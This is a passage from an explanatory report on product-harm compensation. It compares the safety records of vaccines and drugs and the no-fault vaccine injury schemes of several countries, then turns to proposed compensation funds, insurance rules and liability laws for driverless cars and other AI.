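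The ratio of benefit to harm depended heavily on age. If the vaccine prevented 70% of COVID-19 deaths, it would prevent about 39 deaths for each clotting case among people with a 100 in 100,000 chance of dying from the disease in the coming months, but only 0.4 among those with a 1 in 100,000 chance. The vaccine also posed more risk to younger people. *Risk of thrombocytopenia and thromboembolism after covid-19 vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 positive testing* found that people under 50 were about six times as likely as usual to have a rare type of brain clot in the second week after vaccination, while older people had no significant increase.

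Most countries resumed using AstraZeneca's vaccine after about a week, but with different rules. Britain offered people under 30 another vaccine, Italy recommended AstraZeneca's only for people over 60, and Denmark and Norway stopped using it. These decisions can all be reasonable. A country with few infections and plenty of other vaccines loses little by dropping one.

### Thalidomide's return

Thalidomide is the best-known case of a drug that returned after a disaster. It went on sale in 1956 as a sedative, and its German maker recommended it to pregnant women. *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil* estimates that it had harmed some 10,000 children, many of them born with severely shortened limbs, by the time most countries withdrew it in 1961 and 1962.

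In 1965 a doctor reported that thalidomide was effective against a painful complication of leprosy, and oncologists now use it against multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. American women who take it and could become pregnant must join a register, use two forms of contraception and have pregnancy tests, according to *Thalidomide—Then and Now*. The drug is still just as dangerous to a fetus, but it helps these patients much more than it helped people who took it to sleep, and the controls keep it away from most of the people it could harm. *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil* describes gaps in the controls there, where the drug is still used for leprosy.

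### Does the ratio predict survival?

| Product | Serious harm | Benefit | Benefit to harm | Public response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polio vaccine, 1955 | 5 polio cases per 100,000 injections (51 per 100,000 children given Cutter's) | 17 fewer cases of paralysis per 100,000 children | About 4 to 1 | Mostly calm | Resumed after a suspension |
| Oral polio vaccine | 0.07 to 0.4 cases of paralysis per 100,000 children | An end to outbreaks | 100 to 540 to 1 at first, much lower later | Decades of acceptance | Replaced after wild polio had gone |
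| Swine flu vaccine, 1976 | 1 case of Guillain-Barré per 100,000 people | None | 0 | Suspicion and ridicule | Stopped after ten weeks |
| Whole-cell pertussis vaccine | 60 fever seizures per 100,000 children; lasting damage disputed | Far fewer cases and deaths | Probably very high | Refusals and lawsuits | Makers left; later replaced |
| RotaShield, United States | 10 bowel blockages per 100,000 infants | 0.4 to 1.2 fewer deaths per 100,000 | 1 life per 8 to 25 blockages | Doctors kept their trust in vaccine safety checks | Withdrawn |
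| RotaShield, worldwide (estimate) | 10 bowel blockages per 100,000 infants | 135 to 228 fewer deaths per 100,000 | At least 13 to 1 | None | Never widely used |
| LYMErix | None confirmed | 76% fewer cases after three doses | No confirmed harm to compare | Weak demand | Withdrawn |
| Dengvaxia, Philippines | Higher risk for 15% to 20% of children | Lower risk for the others | Unknown | Panic | Suspended |
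| AstraZeneca's vaccine | 0.9 clotting cases per 100,000 doses | About 70% fewer deaths (assumed) | From 39 to 1 down to 0.4 to 1 | Distrust in several countries | Restricted or dropped |
| Thalidomide as a sedative | About 10,000 children harmed | Better sleep | Very low | Outrage | Withdrawn; returned for other uses |

The ratios of benefit to harm are hard to compare because a bowel blockage, a fever seizure and a death are not equally bad. They are also poor predictors of whether a vaccine or drug survives. The 1955 polio vaccine survived with a ratio of about 4 to 1, while the whooping cough vaccine lost most of its American suppliers even though its ratio was probably far higher. The ratios predict better at the extremes, since the swine flu program and thalidomide as a sedative both had very little benefit compared with the injuries they caused.

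Fear of the disease explains more. In 1955 parents knew what polio did to children. By the 1980s few American parents had seen a bad case of whooping cough, and rotavirus deaths were rare in the United States. Dengvaxia is an exception, because dengue was common in the Philippines and people turned against the vaccine anyway. Betrayal aversion should be strongest in cases like this, where the vaccine made some children more vulnerable to the disease it was supposed to prevent.

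People are less willing to accept injuries from a vaccine or drug when a good substitute exists, as AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine shows, although the oral polio vaccine was used for decades alongside a safer one. Whether the injury is real matters surprisingly little. The oral polio vaccine stayed in use even though it paralyzed some people, while fear of an unconfirmed injury contributed to the withdrawal of LYMErix, a Lyme disease vaccine.

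Being open about a product's harms seems to protect later products more than the product itself. Sanofi's own announcement set off the panic over Dengvaxia. But the quick withdrawal of RotaShield may have helped later rotavirus vaccines, which dozens of countries now use even though they also slightly increase the risk of intussusception.

Products also do better when officials can separate the dangerous part from the rest. They could recall Cutter's batches, give young adults a different COVID-19 vaccine and keep thalidomide away from pregnant women. California did something similar when it took Waymo off freeways but left it on city streets. Driverless cars are otherwise in a weaker position than the polio vaccine was in 1955, because people are used to road deaths and anyone who distrusts them can go back to a human driver.

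## How do no-fault schemes for vaccine and drug injuries work?

No-fault schemes pay people injured by a vaccine or drug without requiring proof that anyone was at fault, often in return for limits on lawsuits. The best-known scheme, in the United States, has paid about $5.6 billion since 1988 and has probably helped to keep vaccines on the market. But claimants usually wait years for a decision. There is also very little evidence for the common belief that compensation makes people trust vaccines more.

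### The American program step by step

Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act in 1986, after lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine had driven manufacturers out of the market. The Act created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP), which now covers 16 types of vaccine. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) runs the program, which is funded by a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents (HRSA, 2025). The tax is 75 cents on a flu shot and $2.25 on a combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella.

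The tax used to depend on how many injuries Congress expected from each vaccine. Until 1997 it was $4.56 for the old whooping cough combination and 29 cents for polio vaccine. The flat rate that replaced it is simpler, but a company no longer pays less tax if it makes its vaccine safer.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) describes how a claim proceeds. The injured person files a petition in the US Court of Federal Claims against the Secretary of Health and Human Services, not the manufacturer. Government medical staff review the records, and the Justice Department states whether it accepts the claim. One of eight special masters, court officers who work much like judges, then decides whether to award compensation and, if so, how much.

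There are two ways to show that a vaccine caused an injury. The easier one uses the Vaccine Injury Table, which officially lists injuries for each vaccine and the period in which each must begin. If a person's injury is listed and began within that period, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. Anyone else must show that the vaccine more likely than not caused the injury. This requires a plausible medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and symptoms that began at a suitable time.

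The presumption means that the program knowingly pays some people whom the vaccine did not injure. For example, it covers Guillain-Barré syndrome, the nerve disease that ended the 1976 swine flu program, if symptoms start 3 to 42 days after a flu shot. Suppose 100 million people get the shot and 1.5 in 100,000 people develop the syndrome each year for other reasons. During those 40 days, about

100,000,000 × 0.000015 × 40 ÷ 365 ≈ 164

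of them would fall ill anyway. If the vaccine adds one or two cases per million doses, it causes 100 to 200 more. So the vaccine is responsible for only about 38% to 55% of the people who qualify, and nobody can tell which ones they are. Paying all of them is the only way to be sure of paying the right ones.

A successful claimant can recover medical costs and lost earnings without a fixed limit, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, but no punitive damages. The payment for a death is $250,000. Congress has not raised either figure since 1986, although prices have roughly tripled. The program also pays reasonable legal fees, even for an unsuccessful claim if it had some basis and the person filed it in good faith. Lawyers can't take a share of the award.

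Claimants who accept the special master's decision give up the right to sue the manufacturer over that injury. They can go to an ordinary court if they reject the decision, or if they withdraw after waiting 240 days without one.

### Bruesewitz v. Wyeth

Rejecting the decision is of limited use because the Act also limits what people can sue for. Hannah Bruesewitz was six months old in 1992 when she was vaccinated against whooping cough and began having seizures. Her parents filed a claim in 1995, a month after the government had removed her kind of seizure disorder from the Table, and a special master denied it. They then sued Wyeth, which had taken over the vaccine's maker, for failing to sell a safer design.

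The Supreme Court ruled against them six to two in 2011. The Act protects manufacturers from claims over "unavoidable" side effects of a vaccine that they made properly and sold with proper warnings. The majority decided that this protection ruled out every claim that a different design would have been safer. People can still sue over a contaminated batch or an inadequate warning to doctors.

In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued that the ruling left nobody to make manufacturers improve an outdated vaccine. The objection is serious because American product liability cases usually center on whether a safer design was feasible, as Benavides v. Tesla did. The majority thought regulators and competition would provide enough pressure. Manufacturers replaced the old whooping cough vaccine with the purified one during the 1990s, after the Act had cut the number of lawsuits, so they evidently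 had other reasons to improve it.

### Claims, awards and waiting times

By August 1, 2026, people had filed 30,096 claims, according to HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026). The program had decided 26,670 of them, almost exactly half in the claimant's favor. In 2011 and 2012 the program dismissed more than 4,300 claims, mostly because special masters had found no evidence that vaccines cause autism. In fiscal year 2025, by contrast, 80% of decisions went to claimants.

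Most successful claims now come from adults with fairly minor injuries. Adults filed about 94% of the claims between June 2024 and November 2025, according to Pearlman's *Report from the Department of Justice* (2025). Many concern shoulder injuries caused by a badly placed needle. The government added these injuries to the Table in 2017. The table below uses HRSA's figures for selected fiscal years.

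| Fiscal year | Claims filed | Awards paid | Average award | Lawyers' share of all payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 180 | 169 | $616,000 | 5% |
| 2005 | 735 | 64 | $860,000 | 8% |
| 2015 | 803 | 508 | $402,000 | 9% |
| 2025 | 1,300 | 1,037 | $138,000 | 31% |

The lawyers' share rose partly because awards got smaller, and a shoulder claim can need nearly as much paperwork as a larger one. But 31% is close to what American injury lawyers commonly take from a settlement, so the program has lost much of its original cost advantage.

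HRSA gives an average wait of two to three years, which fits the size of the backlog. About 3,400 claims were pending in August 2026, and at the 2025 rate of 1,307 decisions a year, the special masters would need 2.6 years to clear them. Each special master already closes about 163 cases a year, and Congress has fixed their number at eight.

### COVID-19 vaccines

Claims over COVID-19 vaccines go to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP), not the VICP. Congress created the CICP in 2005 for vaccines and drugs used in declared emergencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Compensation for COVID-19 Vaccine Injuries* describes the two programs as distinct systems, and nearly all the differences favor VICP claimants.

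A CICP claimant has one year from the vaccination to file, while the VICP allows three years from the first symptom. The claimant must prove a direct link with "compelling, reliable, valid, medical, and scientific evidence," according to HRSA's *CICP Fact Sheet*. Department staff decide each claim without a hearing, and no court can review the decision. The program doesn't pay for lawyers or for pain and suffering. The claimant can sue the manufacturer only for willful misconduct, which is very hard to prove.

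Very few claims succeed. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) lists 8,004 decisions by June 1, 2026, of which 149, or 1.9%, found the person eligible. Only 90 people had received any money. Two years earlier, staff had decided 3,483 claims and accepted 92, according to *COVID-19*, a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. Staff then worked much faster but accepted only 57 of the next 4,521 claims, or 1.3%.

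HRSA denies claims that don't meet the strict standard of proof, but it also denies claims when people don't send the required medical records. Without paid lawyers, many of them may not know what to send. About three-quarters of the payments have been under $10,000, according to *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research group KFF. The largest was $5.9 million, for a clotting disorder after a COVID-19 vaccine.

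Two people with the same injury can therefore be treated differently. Someone who develops Guillain-Barré syndrome two weeks after a flu shot gets the presumption and a lawyer paid by the program, while someone who develops it two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccine gets neither.

### Schemes in other countries

Britain's Vaccine Damage Payment Scheme, which dates from 1979, pays a single tax-free sum of £120,000, unchanged since 2007. The claimant must show that a vaccine probably caused an injury that left them at least 60% disabled. A young adult who needs lifelong care gets the same amount as someone with much lower costs. Accepting the payment doesn't prevent a lawsuit, and dozens of people with clotting injuries have sued AstraZeneca. By late 2024, about 17,000 people had claimed over COVID-19 vaccines, and fewer than 200 had succeeded.

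Japan requires much less proof. Its vaccine relief system, which began in the 1970s, can pay when officials cannot rule out that the vaccine caused the illness. It had accepted more than 8,000 claims over COVID-19 vaccines by the end of 2024. A separate fund, which started in 1980 after disasters including thalidomide, covers serious side effects of properly used medicines. Drug companies pay into it according to their sales, and a company whose drug caused an injury pays extra. The fund excludes some drugs with well-known severe effects, such as many cancer treatments. It accepts over 80% of claims and aims to decide most within six months.

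Drug companies in Sweden run their own insurance, which they set up in 1978 partly to avoid a stricter law. If a drug was the most probable cause of an injury, the insurance pays roughly what a court would award, but it doesn't cover side effects that a patient should reasonably put up with given the illness. After a 2009 swine flu vaccine caused narcolepsy in several hundred young Swedes, the government agreed in 2016 to add to their insurance payments, up to a total of 10 million kronor each.

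New Zealand has no special vaccine scheme because its Accident Compensation Corporation has covered almost all accidental injuries since 1974. People injured by medical treatment get care and up to 80% of their lost earnings, and they can't sue for compensation. The same system covers car crashes and vaccine injuries, so it doesn't single out vaccines as dangerous. But causation still matters, because the system generally excludes the ordinary consequences of treatment and pays much less to someone who falls ill naturally.

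COVAX, the international program that supplied COVID-19 vaccines to poorer countries, ran a no-fault compensation scheme for 92 economies, funded by a levy of 10 cents a dose. The payment was 12 times the country's annual GDP per person, multiplied by a factor for the severity of the harm. In a country with a GDP of $2,000 per person, a factor of 1 gave $24,000. This formula kept the scheme affordable and payments in line with local incomes, but the payment for the same death was far smaller in a poorer country.

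| Scheme | Who pays | Link to the vaccine or drug | Can the person still sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, routine vaccines | Tax on vaccines | Presumed for listed injuries, otherwise probable | Only after using the program, and not over design |
| US, emergency vaccines | Federal budget | Compelling evidence | Only for willful misconduct |
| Britain | Government | Probable, with 60% disability | Yes |
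| Japan, vaccines | National and local government | Officials can't rule it out | Yes |
| Japan, drugs | Drug companies | Side effect of proper use | Yes |
| Sweden | Drug companies' insurance | Most probable cause | Not after accepting payment |
| New Zealand | Levies and taxes | Caused by treatment | Only for punitive damages |
| COVAX | Levy on doses | Probable, with lasting harm | Not after accepting payment |

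### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The biggest threat to the American program now comes from the department that runs it. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, became health secretary in 2025. He said the VICP had "devolved into a morass of inefficiency, favoritism, and outright corruption", though KFF notes that he gave no evidence. In July 2025 he wrote that he was working with the attorney general to "fix" it, according to *The Straight Shot* (2025), a newsletter from the consumer advocacy group CSPI.

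Kennedy can add injuries to the Table or remove them, but he must first consult an advisory commission, which has at least 90 days to respond, and then allow 180 days for public comment. Opponents can then challenge the change in court. HHS says it revived a task force on safer childhood vaccines in August 2025 and asked it to work with the commission. In January 2026 two commission members lost their seats before their terms ended, according to news reports relayed by Awesome Capital's *Members removed from federal vaccine injury advisory group* (2026). But the commission's new charter in August kept its overall composition, according to CSPI's *The Straight Shot* (2026).

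Adding autism would probably bankrupt the program. Kennedy wants the program to cover it, although there is no credible evidence that vaccines cause it. About 3.6 million children are born in America each year, and about 1 in 31 American children has an autism diagnosis. If all of the roughly 116,000 children this implies per year received the average 2025 award of $138,000, the annual cost would be $16 billion. The trust fund held $4.66 billion in September 2025, enough for less than four months. A rule that autism must begin soon after a vaccination would exclude many of these children. But lifelong care costs much more than a shoulder injury, and when the government adds an injury to the Table, people can claim for injuries that occurred up to eight years earlier.

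Removing a vaccine could be just as disruptive. In January 2026 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ended its recommendation that all children get six vaccines, including the flu vaccine. A federal court suspended the change in March because the agency had bypassed its expert advisers. AJMC's *Trump Childhood Vaccine Order* (2026) reports that President Trump reinstated the shorter schedule by executive order in August. Kennedy might argue that the VICP should no longer cover these vaccines, because the program is meant for vaccines that the CDC recommends for routine use. The Congressional Research Service's *CDC's Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule* (2026) finds it unclear whether he has the power to remove them from the program.

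Flu vaccines account for three-quarters of the successful claims filed between 2006 and 2024. If they were removed from the program, most of the people it now helps would have to sue manufacturers directly, and the manufacturers might still have to pay the tax, because only Congress can repeal it.

Lawyers for injured people have threatened to sue Kennedy unless he adds more injuries to the Table. His department planned to propose the first injury table for COVID-19 vaccines in November 2026, according to Fierce Pharma's *In compensation push, HHS gears up to draft COVID vaccine injury table*. A sound table would help people with recognized injuries such as myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. But Richard Hughes, a health lawyer, warned that Kennedy might include injuries without good evidence and then argue that no court could review his decision.

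In October 2026 the department also announced a clinic for vaccine injuries, a new monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). The payments will probably increase the number of reports even if injuries don't become more common.

Less controversial reforms have failed in Congress. One bill would have added special masters, linked the payment limits to inflation and moved COVID-19 vaccines into the VICP. Moving the vaccines would also require Congress to tax them.

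Other governments have faced complaints about their schemes. In January 2025, injured and bereaved families asked Britain's COVID-19 inquiry for higher payments and an end to the 60% rule. Global News reported the same year that a private contractor had spent $33.7 million running Canada's national scheme, while injured people had received $16.9 million. The Canadian government later announced that it would run the scheme itself from April 2026. Australia closed its COVID-19 scheme to new claims in September 2024, so anyone injured by a routine vaccine there again has to rely on the courts or ordinary welfare.

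### Supply, prices and lawsuits

There is fairly strong evidence that the VICP helped keep vaccines available. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in Bruesewitz, lawsuits against makers of the combined whooping cough vaccine rose from nine in total between 1978 and 1981 to more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. One maker estimated its possible liability at 200 times its annual sales. The price of a dose rose from well under a dollar in the early 1980s to more than $11 in 1986. The economist Richard Manning concluded in 1994 that the cost of lawsuits explained most of the rise. After the Act took effect, lawsuits fell sharply and the remaining manufacturers kept selling the vaccine.

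*American Action Forum's The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* argues that weakening the program would put supply and prices at risk again. That is plausible, particularly for cheap vaccines with few makers. The program didn't cover LYMErix, the Lyme disease vaccine, and its manufacturer faced lawsuits and poor sales before withdrawing it. But protection from lawsuits doesn't guarantee supply. In the early 2000s the United States ran short of most routine childhood vaccines, mainly because of production problems and because some companies had left the business over low profits.

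Some lawyers now treat a claim with the program as a step toward suing in court. In 2022 hundreds of people sued Merck over Gardasil, its vaccine against the virus that causes most cervical cancer. Most had first filed VICP claims, and many had withdrawn them after 240 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026) reports that one lawyer had filed and withdrawn about 320 claims. A special master refused to award him fees in one case. In 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that people who had missed the program's deadline could not sue.

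The lawyers' choice makes sense if they expect to lose in the program. Only 25% of decided claims over this type of vaccine succeeded, compared with 86% for flu vaccines. A no-fault scheme prevents lawsuits best when it pays most of the people who would otherwise sue, and is much less effective when many people believe a vaccine causes an injury but the scheme's medical experts disagree.

### Speed and fairness

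Congress wanted decisions within 240 days, but the program has rarely come close to that. A 2014 audit found that claims filed since 1999 had taken five and a half years on average, or three and a half years without the autism cases. Claims now take two to three years, which is still a long time for parents paying for a disabled child's care. Nobody can say exactly how much faster this is than a lawsuit, because people with weak cases often never find a lawyer willing to sue, so the claims filed with the program differ from those filed in court.

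A VICP claim is easier to win than a lawsuit. Claimants don't have to prove that the vaccine had a defect, and those with a listed injury usually don't have to prove that the vaccine caused it. The program also helps people whose injuries are too small to interest a lawyer working for a share of the award. Its main unfairness is that it treats listed and unlisted injuries so differently that a change to the Table can decide a claim. Hannah Bruesewitz's parents, for example, would have had a much easier case if they had filed a few weeks earlier.

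### Do payments affect trust?

Supporters often argue that people will be more willing to accept a small risk when they know somebody will look after them if they are harmed. Critics fear that offering compensation draws attention to the danger. Researchers have barely tested either claim.

National vaccination trends don't show whether compensation schemes help preserve public trust. American childhood vaccination rates rose in the years after the VICP began, but a large measles outbreak and a 1993 law providing free vaccines are enough to explain much of the rise. Japan has had a generous scheme since the 1970s, yet HPV vaccination among girls fell from about 70% to under 1% after reports of side effects in 2013 led the government to stop recommending it. So compensation isn't enough to preserve trust on its own, though it might help a little. Many people have never heard of these schemes,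 which would limit any effect on trust, good or bad.

In the closest experiment, Cynthia Cryder, George Loewenstein and colleagues found in 2010 that people thought a medical study was riskier when it offered participants more money. If vaccine compensation works the same way, a prominent offer could put some people off vaccination. But vaccine compensation is closer to insurance than to a research payment, because claimants get money only after an injury, not for taking the risk. A survey experiment could easily compare people who had and had not read about a scheme, though what they said about vaccination might not match what they did.

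Opponents of vaccination do use the payments as evidence. They point to the $5.6 billion and ask why the government would pay so much if vaccines were safe. HRSA replies that about 60% of compensated claims end in settlements in which the government does not accept that the vaccine caused the injury. The number of awards is also tiny compared with the number of doses. Manufacturers distributed 5.65 billion doses from 2006 to 2024, and claims filed in that period led to 11,050 awards, or about two per million doses. (HRSA's own summary rounds this to "approximately 1", which is an unfortunate mistake in a document meant to reassure people.)

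A comparison between countries supports HRSA's point. Japan accepted about 19 COVID-19 claims per million doses, more than 100 times the US rate of 0.14. The two countries mostly used the same vaccines, so the gap must come largely from their rules and from how many people claimed, which makes the number of awards a poor measure of how dangerous a vaccine is.

But the payments show that vaccines sometimes injure people. The government conceded 4,010 of those 11,050 claims, usually because the evidence pointed to the vaccine or the injury met the Table's rules. Settlements make it harder to know how many of the other claimants were injured by a vaccine. Claimants who settle get money sooner but no official answer about what happened, and both sides of the argument can interpret the number of settlements as they like. HRSA could reduce the confusion by publishing, for each type of injury, an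 estimate of how many of the people it paid would have fallen ill anyway.

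## Could a compensation scheme do the same for AI?

A no-fault scheme could work for driverless cars, because it is usually clear whether a crash injured somebody, and a levy of one or two cents a mile would probably cover the cost. A scheme for chatbots would be much harder to run, because nobody can tell which deaths a chatbot caused. No country appears to have a fund for people injured by AI. Britain comes closest, with a law that makes insurers pay the victims of self-driving cars first and settle blame afterwards.

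### Abraham and Rabin's fund

The most detailed proposal comes from two American law professors, Abraham and Rabin (2019). In *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility*, they propose that Congress create a national fund to replace most lawsuits over driverless cars. Manufacturers would pay into it according to their market share at first, and later according to how often and how badly their cars hurt people.

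The fund would pay passengers, pedestrians, cyclists and other bystanders for any bodily injury "arising out of the operation" of the car, without requiring them to prove a defect. The fund would not pay for damaged property, or for injuries that owners caused by neglecting maintenance or software updates. It might also refuse a pedestrian who stepped directly in front of a car, so the girl in Santa Monica would be a difficult case.

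Benefits would include medical costs without a fixed limit, up to $1 million for lost wages, up to $500,000 for listed permanent injuries and up to $1 million for a death. The car owner's insurer would pass each claim to the fund, and an administrative judge would settle disputes. Victims could not sue the manufacturer for compensation, but they could seek punitive damages where state law allowed it. They could also sue outsiders, such as hackers, who caused a crash.

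Crashes with human-driven cars are harder to handle. If everyone in those cars could claim, a drunk driver might collect money from the maker of the automated car he hit. Abraham and Rabin suggest excluding drivers who were grossly at fault when the automated car played little part in the crash.

The fund would start only when 25% of registered vehicles were highly automated. That is about 70 million vehicles in the United States, while Waymo's fleet had 4,488 in November 2026. The plan would therefore not help people injured by driverless cars in the next few years.

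Abraham and Rabin also discuss a 2017 proposal by the law professor Mark Geistfeld that would give a safety multiple direct legal force. Manufacturers would be immune from design claims if testing showed their cars to be at least twice as safe as conventional ones and they warned buyers about the remaining risks. Abraham and Rabin think this standard is too easy to satisfy, because a chainsaw's guard can be badly designed even if the saw is twice as safe as one with no guard. Geistfeld meant his rule for a transitional period, but it would still leave some people with no compensation for injuries caused by a fault that the company could have fixed cheaply.

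### Funds modeled on the vaccine program

In 2016 the energy-security group SAFE recommended a fund like the American vaccine program for early driverless cars, according to Michigan Auto Law (2016), a law firm's website. *Compensation at the Crossroads* (Pearl, 2019) describes how one might work. NHTSA would run it, and a tax on each fully automated car would pay for it. As in the vaccine program, injured people would first have to file a claim, and could then either accept the fund's offer and give up the right to sue the manufacturer, or reject it and go to court. Manufacturers could choose whether to join, but those that did would have to share safety data and make the design changes NHTSA asked for.

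Pearl estimated that a tax of $270 a car would be enough if companies sold 7.4 million automated cars a year, but her arithmetic is wrong. She assumed that automation would prevent 94% of 35,000 fatal crashes, which leaves 2,100, not the 1,050 she used. She made the same mistake with injuries. Correcting both raises the yearly cost from about $2 billion to $3.9 billion and the tax to about $530 a car. That may still be affordable, but another weakness of a tax on sales is that it would be the same for a taxi and a rarely used family car.

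Totaro and Raso (2025), in *Navigating the future*, suggest charging by the mile instead. They would exclude manufacturers that committed fraud or deliberately broke safety standards. They leave many details open, including the size of the payments and whether a victim's own carelessness should matter.

### Britain's insurers pay first

Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must pay anyone who suffers injury or property damage as a result. The victim has to show that the car at least partly caused the accident, but not that it was defective or that anyone was careless. The insurer can reduce the payment if the victim was partly to blame.

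Once the insurer has settled the claim, it can recover the money from anyone else who was liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer. Victims also keep their right to sue. If an owner knowingly skipped a safety-critical software update, the policy can exclude the owner's injuries. The insurer still pays an injured pedestrian, and can then recover the money from the owner if the policy allows it.

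Under this arrangement, an injured person doesn't have to fight a technology company over its software. But the Act doesn't make the manufacturer automatically liable to the insurer, which still has to prove a defect or negligence. If it can't, motorists bear the cost through their premiums, and the manufacturer has less reason to fix the fault. Insurers are better placed than families to win such cases, though, because they can afford experts and spot the same failure in many claims.

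The legal scholar James Goudkamp notes that these rules took effect in April 2021 and cover all of the United Kingdom except Northern Ireland. They have barely been tested in practice because Britain has not yet authorized any cars under its 2024 law on automated vehicles.

### Nuclear-style pools and compulsory insurance

Some AI accidents could cost more than any one company could pay. American nuclear law addresses this problem by making operators share the cost. Operators must carry about $500 million of private insurance for each nuclear site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country contributes up to about $158 million per reactor, which makes a pool of roughly $15 billion. Victims of a major accident don't have to prove fault, but their total compensation can't exceed the pool unless Congress adds money.

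In 2024 the researcher Cristian Trout proposed similar rules for developers of the most advanced AI models. Developers would be liable for catastrophes without proof of fault, up to a limit, and would have to carry insurance. A shared pool gives each company a reason to watch how carefully its rivals behave, but it suits rare disasters better than the ordinary injuries that cars and chatbots cause.

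The Future of Life Institute's model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would go further by making developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. The institute warns that a single failure could be too large for any insurer to cover. If so, strict liability might discourage recklessness but still leave most victims unpaid.

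Compulsory insurance makes more sense for smaller harms. In 2020 the European Parliament recommended it for operators of high-risk AI systems, with payments of up to €2 million for death or injury. Without insurance, a family that wins a case against a bankrupt company may collect very little. But insurers need records of past losses to set a price, and in late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

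| Scheme | Who pays | Injuries covered | What the victim must show | Can the victim still sue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and Rabin | Manufacturers | Bodily injury | The car's operation caused it | Only for punitive damages, or outsiders |
| Pearl | Buyers and sellers of automated cars | Injury and death | The crash caused it | Yes, after rejecting an offer |
| Totaro and Raso | Participating manufacturers, perhaps with federal money | Injury and death | Not settled | Yes, by staying out of the fund |
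| Britain's 2018 Act | The car's insurer | Injury and most property damage | The car at least partly caused the accident | Yes |
| Nuclear-style pool | The operator's insurer, then all operators | Harm from a major accident | The accident caused it | Yes, up to the limit |
| European Parliament, 2020 | The operator's insurer | Injury, property damage and some financial loss | A high-risk system caused it | Yes |

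### New liability rules in Europe

The European Union is changing the rules for lawsuits instead of replacing lawsuits with a compensation scheme. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products newly placed on the market from December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how a product might change as it learns, and whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to do so.

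The injured person still has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but several rules make this easier:

- A company must hand over relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. If it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

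The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under its control. But it can't blame a later software update that it supplied.

These rules could make a large difference in cases like Benavides v. Tesla, where Tesla owed only 33% of the compensation. Under the directive, a third party's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. Tesla would have had to pay all the compensation and then try to recover part of it from the driver. (European courts usually award much less for grief and pain, however.)

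The directive also covers medically recognized psychological harm, which could help families suing chatbot companies. But according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a business that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable under the directive for injuries to people but not for money the agent loses.

European countries can't use national law to limit or exclude this liability, so they couldn't replace these lawsuits with a fund like Abraham and Rabin's. They can still set up compensation schemes for people who can't collect because the company is insolvent or nobody can be held liable.

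A companion law, the AI Liability Directive, failed. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to help people bringing other kinds of claims, mostly those based on fault. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports that the Commission planned to drop it because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among governments. The Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

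The argument has since resumed. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says recent incidents exposed gaps in protection when AI companies' experiments cause harm. The new product rules compensate only natural persons, so a company hacked by another firm's AI agents could not claim under them. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law, while the center-right member Arba Kokalari said the existing AI Act was enough.

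### American bills

American claims over AI still depend mostly on ordinary state law. Negligence can be hard to prove while companies are working out which precautions are reasonable. But in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Anat Lior says courts don't always need to understand the software. If a driverless car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone.

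Two Senate bills from 2025 would move the law in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue the developers in federal court. The RISE Act, from Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from many claims when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish information about how the systems work. Neither bill has become law, and neither would create a compensation fund. The RISE Act would limit some patients' right to sue without giving them the guaranteed payment that vaccine claimants get in exchange.

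States have acted too. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously. Federal law could override some state rules. A December 2025 order from President Trump called for a national framework, but only Congress or the courts can set state laws aside. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes OpenAI's June 2026 plan to write recent laws from California, New York and Illinois into federal law. The California law in that plan is mainly about publishing safety plans and reporting incidents, so copying it would do little to compensate injured people.

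### What would a fund cost?

In the earlier example, driverless cars kill 8,000 people a year. If they drive 3.2 trillion miles and the fund pays $2 million for each death, the levy is

8,000 × $2 million ÷ 3.2 trillion miles = $0.005, or 0.5 cents a mile.

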